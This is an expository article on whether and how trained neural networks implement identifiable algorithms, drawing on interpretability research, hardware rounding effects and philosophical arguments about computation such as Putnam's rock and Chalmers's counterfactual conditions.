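# Identifying the algorithms that trained neural networks implement

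## What it means for a trained network to run an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a large calculation whose details come from training rather than from a programmer. These networks translate, write software and prove theorems, but nobody can say what steps they follow for most of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work back from the numbers inside a trained network to a procedure that a person could follow. This assumes that such a procedure exists. Philosophers have long argued over what makes it true that a physical thing carries out one computation rather than another, and the question becomes a practical one for trained networks because no designer chose their computation.

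### Networks and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant of its own, and usually applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which goes to the next layer. The weights, which here include the constants, stay the same while the network is in use, while the activations change with the input.

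Training starts from random weights. A program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with more examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. The people who run it choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, but not the weights.

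A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Most language models are transformers, in which the calculation at one position in the text can use activations from earlier positions.

### One function, two algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that computes the output from the input through intermediate values. *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives the example of a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The function is 2x+2. One algorithm for it doubles the input and then adds two. Another adds one and then doubles the result, which is 2(x+1).

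| Input | Intermediate value if doubling comes first | Intermediate value if adding comes first | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

The two expressions are equal for every number, so testing more inputs cannot distinguish them. Timing cannot distinguish them either, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic for 3 as for 3 million.

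Behaviour provides some evidence about which algorithm a network runs. A network that had only memorised four answers would probably go wrong on 5. Mistakes can be informative too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in text. A procedure that counted the letters one at a time should fail about equally often on both, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have relied on that alone. But a network that computes 2x+2 without error provides no such evidence.

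On the usual view one has to look inside. Morrison finds this view in the philosophy of computation and in mechanistic interpretability alike: the network implements 2(x+1) only if some intermediate part of it corresponds to x+1, and it implements 2x+2 only if some part corresponds to 2x. Given the input 3, then, something inside should stand at 4 or at 6. (The input 1 is useless for this purpose, because both intermediate values are 2.)

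Whether a network runs a given algorithm depends on what "corresponds" means. Suppose a network has one input, one intermediate unit and one output, with no activation function. The intermediate unit computes h = wx + b, and the output is vh + c. The output equals 2x+2 for every x exactly when vw = 2 and vb + c = 2, and many settings of the four parameters satisfy these two equations. Setting w = 2, b = 0, v = 1 and c = 2 gives h = 2x, so the network doubles first. Setting w = 1, b = 1, v = 2 and c = 0 gives h = x+1, so it adds first. Setting w = 4, b = 1, v = ½ and c = 1½ gives h = 4x+1, which appears in neither algorithm, but an observer could calculate 2x from it as (h−1)/2, or x+1 as (h+3)/4. This third network runs neither algorithm if h must equal the intermediate value exactly. If it is enough that some formula recovers the value from h, all three networks run both algorithms.

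This kind of freedom is normal in linear networks, whose units output their sums unchanged. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) notes that many settings of the weights in such a network solve the same task, but that this freedom disappears when training penalises large weights. In the toy network, a penalty on the squares of w and v drives both of them to √2 (or both to −√2), splitting the doubling equally between the two layers. The penalty picks out particular multipliers without favouring either of the two recipes.

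### Marr's three levels

The standard vocabulary for these distinctions comes from Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision. He described three levels and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the total stays the same if the goods are reordered or paid for in two piles, and a refund cancels a purchase. Together, these conditions define addition. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what procedure it uses to add them. With decimal numerals, the procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr's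 other example is a computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe.

The way numbers are written affects which operations are easy. Multiplication, for example, is hard in Roman numerals. Powers of 10 are easy to recognize in decimal but hard to recognize in binary, and the reverse is true for powers of 2. So anyone looking for an algorithm in a network is looking for both the steps and the code the network uses to represent its values, neither of which the designers chose.

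He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate the levels for language models with grammar. At the computational level, one can claim that a model completes sentences grammatically. A claim about the algorithm is that the model first locates the subject, then determines whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. A claim about implementation is that a certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject. Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with many options at each one, so researchers can understand one level completely and still be ignorant of another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think this is true of neural networks. They put the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at the level of implementation, where researchers know essentially everything,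 and the open problems at the levels above.

The algorithm is harder to separate from its implementation in a neural network than in the cash register. Ku and colleagues remark that neural networks blur the line between the two. In the toy network, for example, "multiply by 2, then add 0" describes both a piece of the mechanism and a step of the procedure.

### Source code and weights

People rarely need to ask which algorithm ordinary software is running. To compute 2(x+1), a programmer writes one line that adds one to x and stores the result under a name, then another that doubles the named value. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, assigns that value a place in the machine. It may merge or reorder steps to save time, but it follows rules that somebody wrote, and a patient engineer can work backwards through them.

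A trained network has no source code to recover. Chris Olah's 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, contrasts software, which goes from goals to source code to a compiled program, with a network, which goes from a training objective straight to its weights. An earlier note by Olah, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the machine's memory. People who reverse engineer compiled software without its source also lack the variable names, and they have to work out which stretches of memory form a single variable before they can ask what it means.

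Reconstructing a network's algorithm is like reverse engineering compiled software, but only up to a point. Compiled software normally had source code, so an engineer's reconstruction can be right or wrong about something that once existed. A trained network has no such original, so if one reconstruction of its algorithm is correct and another is not, that must be because of facts about the network itself.

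### Why the arithmetic is not the explanation

A network's output can always be explained by listing, in order, every multiplication and addition that the network performs on the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation and point out that it amounts to a formal proof. For the toy network that adds first, the explanation for the input 3 is 1×3 + 1 = 4, then 2×4 + 0 = 8. Each line follows from the weights and the rules of arithmetic, so the output must be 8. The explanation is accurate and complete, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi deny that it is normally a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

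The objection makes more sense for the network that Morrison trained on the example than for this small one, whose trace is practically the algorithm. Morrison's network has layers of 1, 8, 4, 8 and 1 units, with 80 weights between units and 21 constants. The trace for the input 3 runs to 80 multiplications, from which the reader learns that 3 gives roughly 8. The trace for 4 is another 80 with different numbers. Neither trace identifies any value, or combination of values, as standing for x+1, or shows what the two calculations have in common. In a large language model, the trace for a single word runs to billions of multiplications.

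A network's complete list of weights covers every input at once, so one could call the list itself the algorithm. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, considers this suggestion within a formal theory. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows are labeled with the names of operations. A program implements the algorithm if one can obtain the program by replacing each arrow with a suitable subprogram. A network's full sequence of matrices qualifies as an algorithm under this definition, but Seiller objects that it is uninformative. He argues that people should be able to understand an algorithm and communicate it to others, so it should be much shorter than the program. Formally, a program P has a succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f(n)/n goes to zero as n grows.

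It follows that almost no large program has a succinct algorithm. There are about 2ⁿ programs of n bits, but only about 2 to the power f(n) descriptions of f(n) bits, so if each description unfolds into one program, there are far too few descriptions to cover all the programs. The argument depends on that condition. If an arrow could be replaced by anything, a single arrow labelled "compute the output" would be a succinct algorithm for every program.

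Seiller concludes that we should not expect a generic setting of a network's weights to have a succinct algorithm. But gradient descent does not pick evenly from all possible settings, and it may well favour the rare ones that do have one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that successful networks contain structure worth finding, because accurate prediction on new data would otherwise be a miracle. This is a fair reason to expect regularities inside a network that performs well, but a weaker reason to expect steps that a human could understand. They treat the claim that humans could understand them as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

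### Three questions

Whether trained networks implement algorithms at all is an open question. Morrison observed in 2024 that researchers had found the relevant parts for only a handful of tasks in a handful of networks, and that some philosophers and neuroscientists had given up on algorithms as a way of understanding networks. He would rather keep algorithms but test for them by how fast a network learns related tasks. The search has gone better since then. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposed as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Even so, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company, had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of networks and towards safety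 work with nearer-term benefits. An intelligible neuron is only a candidate for a variable in an algorithm, and researchers still have to show that it takes part in the algorithm's steps. Finding some mapping between the algorithm and the network is not enough to show this. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), if there are no limits on the mapping, then under minimal conditions every network implements every algorithm.

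A network can implement more than one algorithm without any problem if the algorithms differ only in how much detail they give. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes remainders, and another subtracts repeatedly. As Seiller points out, any program that implements the subtracting version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of getting a remainder. But neither doubling first nor adding first is a more detailed version of the other. If the evidence fitted both equally well, it would be hard to defend the claim to have found the network's algorithm.

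Knowing the algorithm helps explain what a network does only if it adds something to the function, which already specifies that 3 gives 8. For example, the algorithm can help predict what happens when a part goes wrong. Suppose a fault raises the intermediate value by one while the input is 3. A network that doubles first would output 9, while one that adds first would output 10.

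## What the hardware and architecture fix, and what training leaves open

Someone who wants to raise an intermediate value by one has to know where the network stores it. In an ordinary computer the location is usually known, because engineers decided in advance which physical states would represent which numbers. A trained network runs on such a computer, so each activation can be read as a number, but the engineers' decisions don't determine what the activations represent.

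### From voltages to activations

In the toy network that adds first, an input of 3 gives the intermediate unit a value of 4, but the chip contains only wires at higher and lower voltages. The chip's designers chose one range of voltages to count as 1 and another to count as 0. (Physics alone may not determine which is which, a difficulty that matters for the philosophy of computation.) A number format then defines how a row of bits represents a number. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the first bit gives the sign, the next eight give the exponent of a power of two, and the last seven give the binary digits after a leading 1. The number 4 is 1.0 × 2², so its bits are 0 10000001 0000000. The middle group is 129 in binary because the format adds 127 to the exponent.

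At a higher level, libraries group long series of additions and multiplications into matrix operations, and the network's programmers specify which matrices to multiply and where to put the results.

| What stands for what | Who decided | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages for bits | Chip designers | Apply known inputs and measure the outputs |
| Bits for numbers | Standards bodies and chip makers | Compare the stored bits with the format |
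| Additions and multiplications for a matrix operation | Chip makers and the writers of libraries and compilers | Recompute the result at higher precision |
| Matrix operations for parts of the network | The network's programmers | Read the code |
| Stored numbers for the activations of particular units | The network's programmers | Run an input and recompute the activation |
| Activations for the variables of an algorithm | Nobody | No agreed method |

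The three toy networks that compute 2x+2 could run on the same chip with identical code. For the input 3, their intermediate units have the values 6, 4 and 13. The items in the first five rows of the table guarantee that these activations are correct, but they do not show whether 13 represents 4, 6 or neither. In a larger network, a variable may be represented by a direction in activation space rather than a single unit, so researchers do not even know in advance where to look.

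### The same weights on different chips

A network's weights are a file of labelled numbers that does not depend on any particular chip. A compiler translates the network's matrix operations into instructions for whatever processor is available. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, ran AlphaFold 3 from one file of weights on six kinds of processor. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind network that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules bound to them. Running it on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, took seven extra lines of code.

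The six processors produced different numbers because computers round, so the order of addition can change a sum. Between 256 and 512, for example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Chips split long sums between many parallel adders, and different chips split them differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of variation in GPUs, the graphics chips that run most networks. The matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs do arithmetic differently from one generation to the next, and the company has not documented how. Researchers have had to reconstruct the details from outside, as in *Hawkeye* (2026), which reproduces the results on ordinary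 processors.

Cooper and colleagues compared a standard 32-bit method on three GPU models. When two GPU models gave different results, most elements of the output differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Such small differences matter when a network's top options have nearly equal scores. A language model that assigns two words almost equal probability may pick one on one chip and the other on another, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word. Yuan and colleagues (2025), whose results Cooper and colleagues summarise, found that reasoning models running in bfloat16 diverged on practically every problem within about the first 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

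AlphaFold 3 also has to choose, since it generates five candidate structures and ranks them. Pazienza tested it on 60 proteins with bound molecules, using five random seeds for each. Switching from one generation of TPU to another changed the top-ranked candidate in 18.0% of the 300 predictions. But the structures barely moved, and changing the processor changed whether a prediction was correct less than 4% of the time, compared with about 10% for a new random seed. An exploratory analysis traced the changes in ranking to near-ties, and more precise arithmetic made five of the processors agree almost always.

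One can usually ignore the hardware when explaining how a trained network reaches its answer, as long as the proposed steps do not depend on differences as small as rounding errors. Rounding differences can make two chips break a near-tie differently, but both chips still follow the same procedure. An alleged algorithm that appeared on one chip but not on another would probably be an artefact of rounding.

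The hardware is harder to ignore during training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that a training run can repeat exactly on the same GPU and still differ from an identically configured run on another GPU model. Thousands of updates may enlarge the difference, so the choice of chip could affect the final weights.

### Two meanings of implementation

Marr's lowest level covers both how hardware realises a computational architecture and how algorithms run on that architecture. A computational architecture is the organised set of components that process representations, such as a computer's central processor and memory. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) separates the two relations by restoring the architecture as its own level, which Marr and Tomaso Poggio had included in 1976 and Marr later dropped.

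"Implementation" can refer to two relations. A GPU implements a transformer when its circuits carry out the transformer's matrix operations, which engineers can verify. A transformer with particular weights may also implement an algorithm, such as "add one, then double", that nobody specified in advance.

The program that multiplies a network's matrices would also run with random weights, so it cannot be what distinguishes a network that adds first from one that doubles first. Confusing this program with any algorithm learned in training makes the question of whether a network implements an algorithm look trivial, because everything that runs on a computer does so through some algorithm.

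### What each level rules out

The hardware and architecture rule out some algorithms but don't determine which one a network uses. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* distinguishes physical details that constrain algorithms from those that only support running them. How a manufacturer treats silicon with impurities is vital to a chip but doesn't affect which algorithms it can run. Finite memory does constrain them, and so does the number format. For example, a network that kept a running count in one bfloat16 number, adding 1 each time, would get stuck at 256. To count further, it would need another code, such as a separate unit for the hundreds.

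The architecture limits how many steps a network can run in sequence. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the weights of small networks without training. To find the greatest common divisor, an agent used the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm. Each round replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A−B|, min(A, B)), until the second number is zero and the first is the answer. Starting from (12, 8), the pairs are (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), which gives 4.

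Three units that replace negative sums with zero are enough for one round. If p, q and r are the outputs for A−B, B−A and B, then |A−B| = p + q and min(A, B) = r − q. The agent's network repeats a three-unit block 1,000 times, exactly the number the pair 999 and 1 requires. With 50 repetitions, it would get that pair wrong.

A transformer also needs the right kinds of parts for its task. Its attention heads move information between positions in a sequence, while its feed-forward parts work on one position at a time. *Weights to Code* (2026) reports attempts to extract readable programs from transformers built for the purpose. On a task that required adding the last two inputs, all three attempts with one layer and no attention heads failed, while all three with one head succeeded. Finding whether the sum of the last two inputs was odd or even took both a head and a feed-forward part.

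A network's architecture usually leaves several algorithms possible, and which one it learns can depend on the training data. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* describes an experiment by Jarvis and colleagues with four data points, each with coordinates x, y and z. The class of a point depends on whether x and y match, but z also separates the classes by a gap. When the gap was large, a network with one intermediate layer used z and represented the four points with two neurons. When the gap was small, a network with the same architecture ignored z and used a separate neuron for each point. Jarvis and colleagues explained the switch as a race between two solutions that train at different speeds. The later paper derives the same switch from a penalty on large weights and activations.

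### Why a record of training does not supply the algorithm

Engineers can save every weight after every step of training, along with the data that produced each change, but this record may not be enough to identify the algorithm the network learned. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that the learning process is opaque even to people with full access to it. They distinguish this from the opacity of a finished network's predictions. They compare training to complex systems in nature and attribute its opacity to three features: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback between the weights during training, and sensitivity to the data.

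The toy network, with h = wx + b and output vh + c, illustrates the first two. With very small training steps and no penalty on large weights, gradient descent leaves w² + b² − v² unchanged. This quantity is 3 for the network that doubles first and −2 for the one that adds first. If all the parameters start close to zero, the quantity stays close to zero, so training arrives at neither network.

The signs of the weights also depend on their starting values. The product vw must end at 2, so w and v must have the same sign, and a tiny difference in those values can decide which. Stein and Raidl compare this kind of sensitivity to a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. The weights also feed back on each other, because the change in each one at every step depends on the other.

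Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since removing its sources would change how networks learn. That may be too pessimistic for small networks, where a conserved quantity can explain a good deal, but we have no comparably simple calculation for a language model. People can still work out what a set of weights does without knowing how training produced it, even though the record of training is a poor substitute for source code.

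### A chip and a brain

Designers specify everything in a microprocessor, including its variables and steps. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used one to test the standard methods of neuroscience on a system whose workings they already knew. They chose the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors well enough to simulate it starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the activity of every part of the simulated chip and disable any part they chose, as researchers can with an artificial neural network.

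"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a chip running three video games, in which transistors were disabled one at a time by forcing them to stay on. The test was whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped just one. Nearly half had no effect. The 186 belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, and the games differ in which parts they need, so a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong when disabled isn't specific to that game.

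Other methods misled in subtler ways. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions of the chip correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator (both are small internal stores), but missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those are real variables, but finding them did not reveal how the processor carries out an instruction.

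Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used the methods naively and that three games are a narrow set of behaviours. They think the faults would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that anyone who already knew about adders could have searched for one. This suggests that researchers should start with a specific hypothesis about an algorithm rather than survey the parts and hope that one emerges. The chip was running an algorithm, so the methods' failure to reveal it is not evidence that networks lack algorithms.

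Nobody specified any part of a brain, so researchers have to discover even its architecture. According to Piccinini, Marr left architecture out of his account partly because learning a nervous system's architecture requires studying the only implementation there is. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* is nevertheless optimistic that a few biological details will help a great deal. Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. Under these two conditions, if two variables vary independently, two neurons can represent them with the least energy when each neuron represents one variable. This would make the variables easier to find, though the paper concedes that its general thesis is far from proven. Researchers who study artificial networks at least have the architecture and every activation from the start.

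### Programs compiled into weights

One can also start from the algorithm and derive the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language for operations on sequences, into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. Its intermediate variable, is_x, is 1 where the letter is x and 0 elsewhere. For the text "xacx", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1, and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

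The compiler reserves separate coordinates for each variable. In this network, 14 numbers represent each position in the text: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the fraction. The last row of the table therefore has an answer for this network, and anyone can look up is_x and read its value. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the weights are readable because of the compiler, not because of anything the network learned.

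Even light training can disturb this arrangement. Lindner and colleagues compressed their compiled networks by training a single matrix that mapped the coordinates into a smaller space. They kept all other weights fixed and penalised departures from each layer's original output. The network that computes fractions of x shrank from 14 dimensions to six with no loss of performance. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the originals. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means identical direction.

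Lindner and colleagues traced the mismatch to the variable that gives each number's place in the sorted list. The compiler had used a separate coordinate for each possible place, whereas the compressed network seemed to encode the place as the size of a single coordinate. They concluded that the original program no longer described the network exactly. But the network may still follow the same steps, working out each number's place and then moving the number there, with only the encoding of the place changed.

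In Mehta and colleagues' study, AI agents wrote network weights directly instead of using a compiler. All 26 runs with the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 100% accuracy on arithmetic, sorting and similar tasks, usually by writing a textbook algorithm into the weights. To test readability, another session of the same model had to rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words. All the rebuilt networks for these tasks also reached 100%, with an average of 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. Networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many. This suggests that the descriptions captured the networks' design as well as their function.

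### Trained plates and circuits

Some trained systems lack a specification even at the lower levels. Quanta Magazine's *How to Make the Universe Think for Us* describes a device from Peter McMahon's group at Cornell University that reads handwritten digits with a titanium plate bolted to a speaker. The researchers convert the image into one sound and the adjustable weights into another, and shake the plate with both. The answer depends on when the resulting sound is loudest, so a peak in the sixth millisecond means 6. The plate was right 87% of the time. An electronic circuit trained the same way reached 93%, and a system that mixes laser light in a crystal reached 97%.

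The plate's designers specified how to encode the input and the weights and how to read the output, but they did not divide its vibrations into bits, layers or units. They trained the plate with the help of a digital model of its behaviour, because they could not run the plate backwards to work out how to adjust the weights. To argue that the plate implements a particular algorithm, one would first have to decide which features of its vibration count as activations.

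A circuit built by Sam Dillavou and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania uses voltages as neurons and variable resistors as weights. It adjusts the resistors itself, and it learned to distinguish three types of flower with 95% accuracy. Its designers chose voltages as the activations but, as with any trained network, did not specify what those activations represent.

### Training that starts from a known algorithm

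In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise between programming and training. Designers sometimes model a network's layout on a known algorithm and then train the weights freely. The trained weights may have nothing to do with the algorithm even though the layout still resembles it, which Zhang and colleagues call the algorithmic alignment gap. They want an interpretation that depends on the particular weights, rather than one that would fit any network with the same layout.

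Their example is classifying textures in images. The scattering transform, an established algorithm, compares each part of an image with wavelets, which are small wave patterns of different widths and directions. It records the strength of each match, repeats the process on the results, and averages over larger areas. Zhang and colleagues built a network whose initial weights carry out this transform exactly, then trained it on images. In some runs they added a penalty of λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖², where Θ₀ is the initial weights, Θ is the current weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

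The table gives the accuracy on new images after training on all the available data. DTD is a collection of textures, and MINC-2500 shows materials in more varied scenes.

| Network | DTD | MINC-2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering transform left unchanged, with a trained classifier on top | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| Starts from the transform, strong penalty (λ = 1) | 40.8% | 50.0% |
| Starts from the transform, no penalty | 43.3% | 57.2% |
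| Same layout, random initial weights, no penalty | 34.1% | 55.4% |

To check whether the algorithm remained after training, Zhang and colleagues found the wavelet that best matched each trained filter (a small grid of weights that the network slides over the image). With the strong penalty, the wavelets' directions, frequencies and widths hardly changed. Without it, they changed considerably on three of the four image collections in the study. The filters of the network that started from random weights failed even a minimal test for being wavelets.

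This is good evidence that the penalised network still uses wavelets, but weaker evidence that it still runs the scattering transform. Training also lets the network combine channels that the original transform keeps separate, and checks on individual filters would not detect this. The improvement over the unchanged transform must come from something that training altered. On both datasets, accuracy rose as the penalty was relaxed, so the most accurate version is also the one least likely to be running the original algorithm.

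## Why matching states to steps is not enough for computation

Zhang and colleagues judged whether an algorithm had survived training by comparing parts of the trained network with parts of the scattering transform. They knew which parts to compare because they had built the network from the transform. Most trained networks aren't built from a known algorithm, so researchers have to find the pairing between network and algorithm themselves. Philosophers have argued for decades about how much such a pairing proves, usually in debates about brains, rocks and calculators. It proves almost nothing if there are no limits on which pairings count.

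### Labelling a rock

On the simple mapping account, a physical system implements a computation if someone can sort its physical states into types and pair them with the computation's states so that whenever the computation goes from one state to another, the system goes from the one paired type to the other. Richmond's example in *How Computation Explains* is a calculator, which adds because pressing 5 and then 7 takes it from states paired with 5 and 7 to a state paired with 12. Richmond suspects that a computer scientist would define computing in much the same way.

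In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. A rock, for example, might pass through four physical states in four minutes, r1 to r4, each specified down to the last particle. Putnam assumed that such states never repeat, because radiation from outside keeps changing the rock. If we count r1 and r3 as state A, and r2 and r4 as state B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like an automaton that switches back and forth between two states. The same rock also matches an automaton that goes from A to B and stays there, if we count r1 as A and the other three states as B.

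| Time | State of the rock | Label for the automaton that switches | Label for the automaton that stays in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | A | A |
| 12:01 | r2 | B | B |
| 12:02 | r3 | A | B |
| 12:03 | r4 | B | B |

The mapping works because one writes down the rock's history first and chooses the labels afterwards. The labels cannot be used to predict anything, because at 12:04 the rock will be in a fifth state that one can call A or B as required. Seiller's demand that an algorithm be much shorter than the program would not rule out this mapping, since the two-state automaton is already short and only the list of labels grows with every minute.

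The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim in 1992 about the wall behind him. He thought some pattern in the movements of its molecules must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, and that a big enough wall would run any program. Searle offered no proof, but *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) describes one that Copeland published in 1996. Copeland's proof lets the computer's memory registers occupy different parts of the object at different times.

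Putnam and Searle were attacking the idea that having a mind means running the right program. If a rock runs every program, then it runs the one that is supposed to produce a mind. But their arguments would also undermine more ordinary explanations. Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* gives the example of a laptop whose sorting time grows with n², where n is the length of the list. The usual explanation is that it runs selection sort, whereas mergesort would take time proportional to n log n. For a thousand items, that is roughly a million steps against ten thousand. If the laptop implements both algorithms, as everything does on the simple mapping account, then selection sort cannot explain why it is slow.

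Some philosophers accept the consequence. Schweizer defends the simple mapping account and concludes that observers ascribe the implementation of a procedure to a physical system, so it is not an intrinsic property of the system. On this view, two researchers who found different algorithms in the same network would not necessarily disagree about anything in the network.

### What the rock would have done

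Most philosophers have instead looked for stricter conditions. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that Putnam's labels reproduce only a trace, meaning the sequence of states on a single run. He doesn't rest his objection on "r1 or r3" being an unnatural state, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states. The rock went from r1 to r2 under particular conditions of heat and radiation, and if a cloud had passed over, it might have gone into a state that has no label. Chalmers requires that if the system were in a state labelled A, it would reliably go into one labelled B, however it had got there. The labels must also cover transitions that never occur. If the automaton has a rule leading from C to D, some possible state of the rock must count as C, and the rock would have to go from that state to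 one that counts as D.

Chalmers then finds that these conditions are surprisingly easy to meet. A clock goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever the conditions around it. A dial stays wherever someone sets it, and marks on a rock can serve as the dial. A system that contains both a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states are labeled as before. If some of the automaton's states are missing from that sequence, the clock's states with the dial at 2 can be labeled as a second sequence that starts from one of the missing states.

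Matching states to steps is harder when a computation takes inputs, because the system has to respond correctly to each possible input. But a record of past inputs is enough to overcome this difficulty. Chalmers compares a machine that answers zero to every number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then answers zero. If the simple machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, one can calculate from the record which state the prime tester would be in and label the simple machine's state accordingly. The simple machine then counts as testing for primes on this definition.

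The same argument can be made about trained networks. If no two inputs give the same activations in some layer, those activations identify the input, and a sufficiently unrestricted labelling can map them to any intermediate value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* discusses a 2025 theorem that revives the triviality argument for networks under similar assumptions.

Chalmers's solution is to replace finite automata, whose states have no parts, with combinatorial state automata, whose states are lists of values, like the squares on a strip of tape. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each item on the list, and each region must change as the rules require for every combination of values. For example, a counter that repeatedly runs through 00, 01, 10 and 11 is easy to find in any clock if its four states are treated as having no parts. But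 a combinatorial version needs one part for the right digit, which flips at every step, and another for the left digit, which flips only when the right digit is 1. If someone changed the left digit, the right digit would still have to flip at every step. A clock whose states were labelled afterwards will usually have no such parts.

Some ordinary finite automaton can compute anything that a given combinatorial automaton can, but the combinatorial automaton is much harder to implement. Chalmers expects very few physical systems to have the structure of a complex one. Rocks still implement some very simple automata, but Shagrir considers this harmless. Other philosophers have tried to restrict directly how physical states are sorted. For example, Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* proposes a condition on which physical states can implement the same computational state.

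*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) argues against appealing to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Bishop defends a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. The argument may matter for whether a machine has experiences, since it is odd to suppose that experience depends on connections the machine never uses. It matters less for explaining a network, because people who ask which algorithm a network runs usually want to know what it would do with other inputs, and a trace for one input doesn't show that.

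### One device, two gates

Even reliable parts may not determine which computation a device performs. Curtis-Trudel describes a circuit with two inputs that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The function it computes depends on which voltage stands for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V is 1 and 0 V is 0 | If 5 V is 0 and 0 V is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
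| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The circuit is an AND gate under the first labelling, giving 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate under the second, giving 1 if at least one input is 1.

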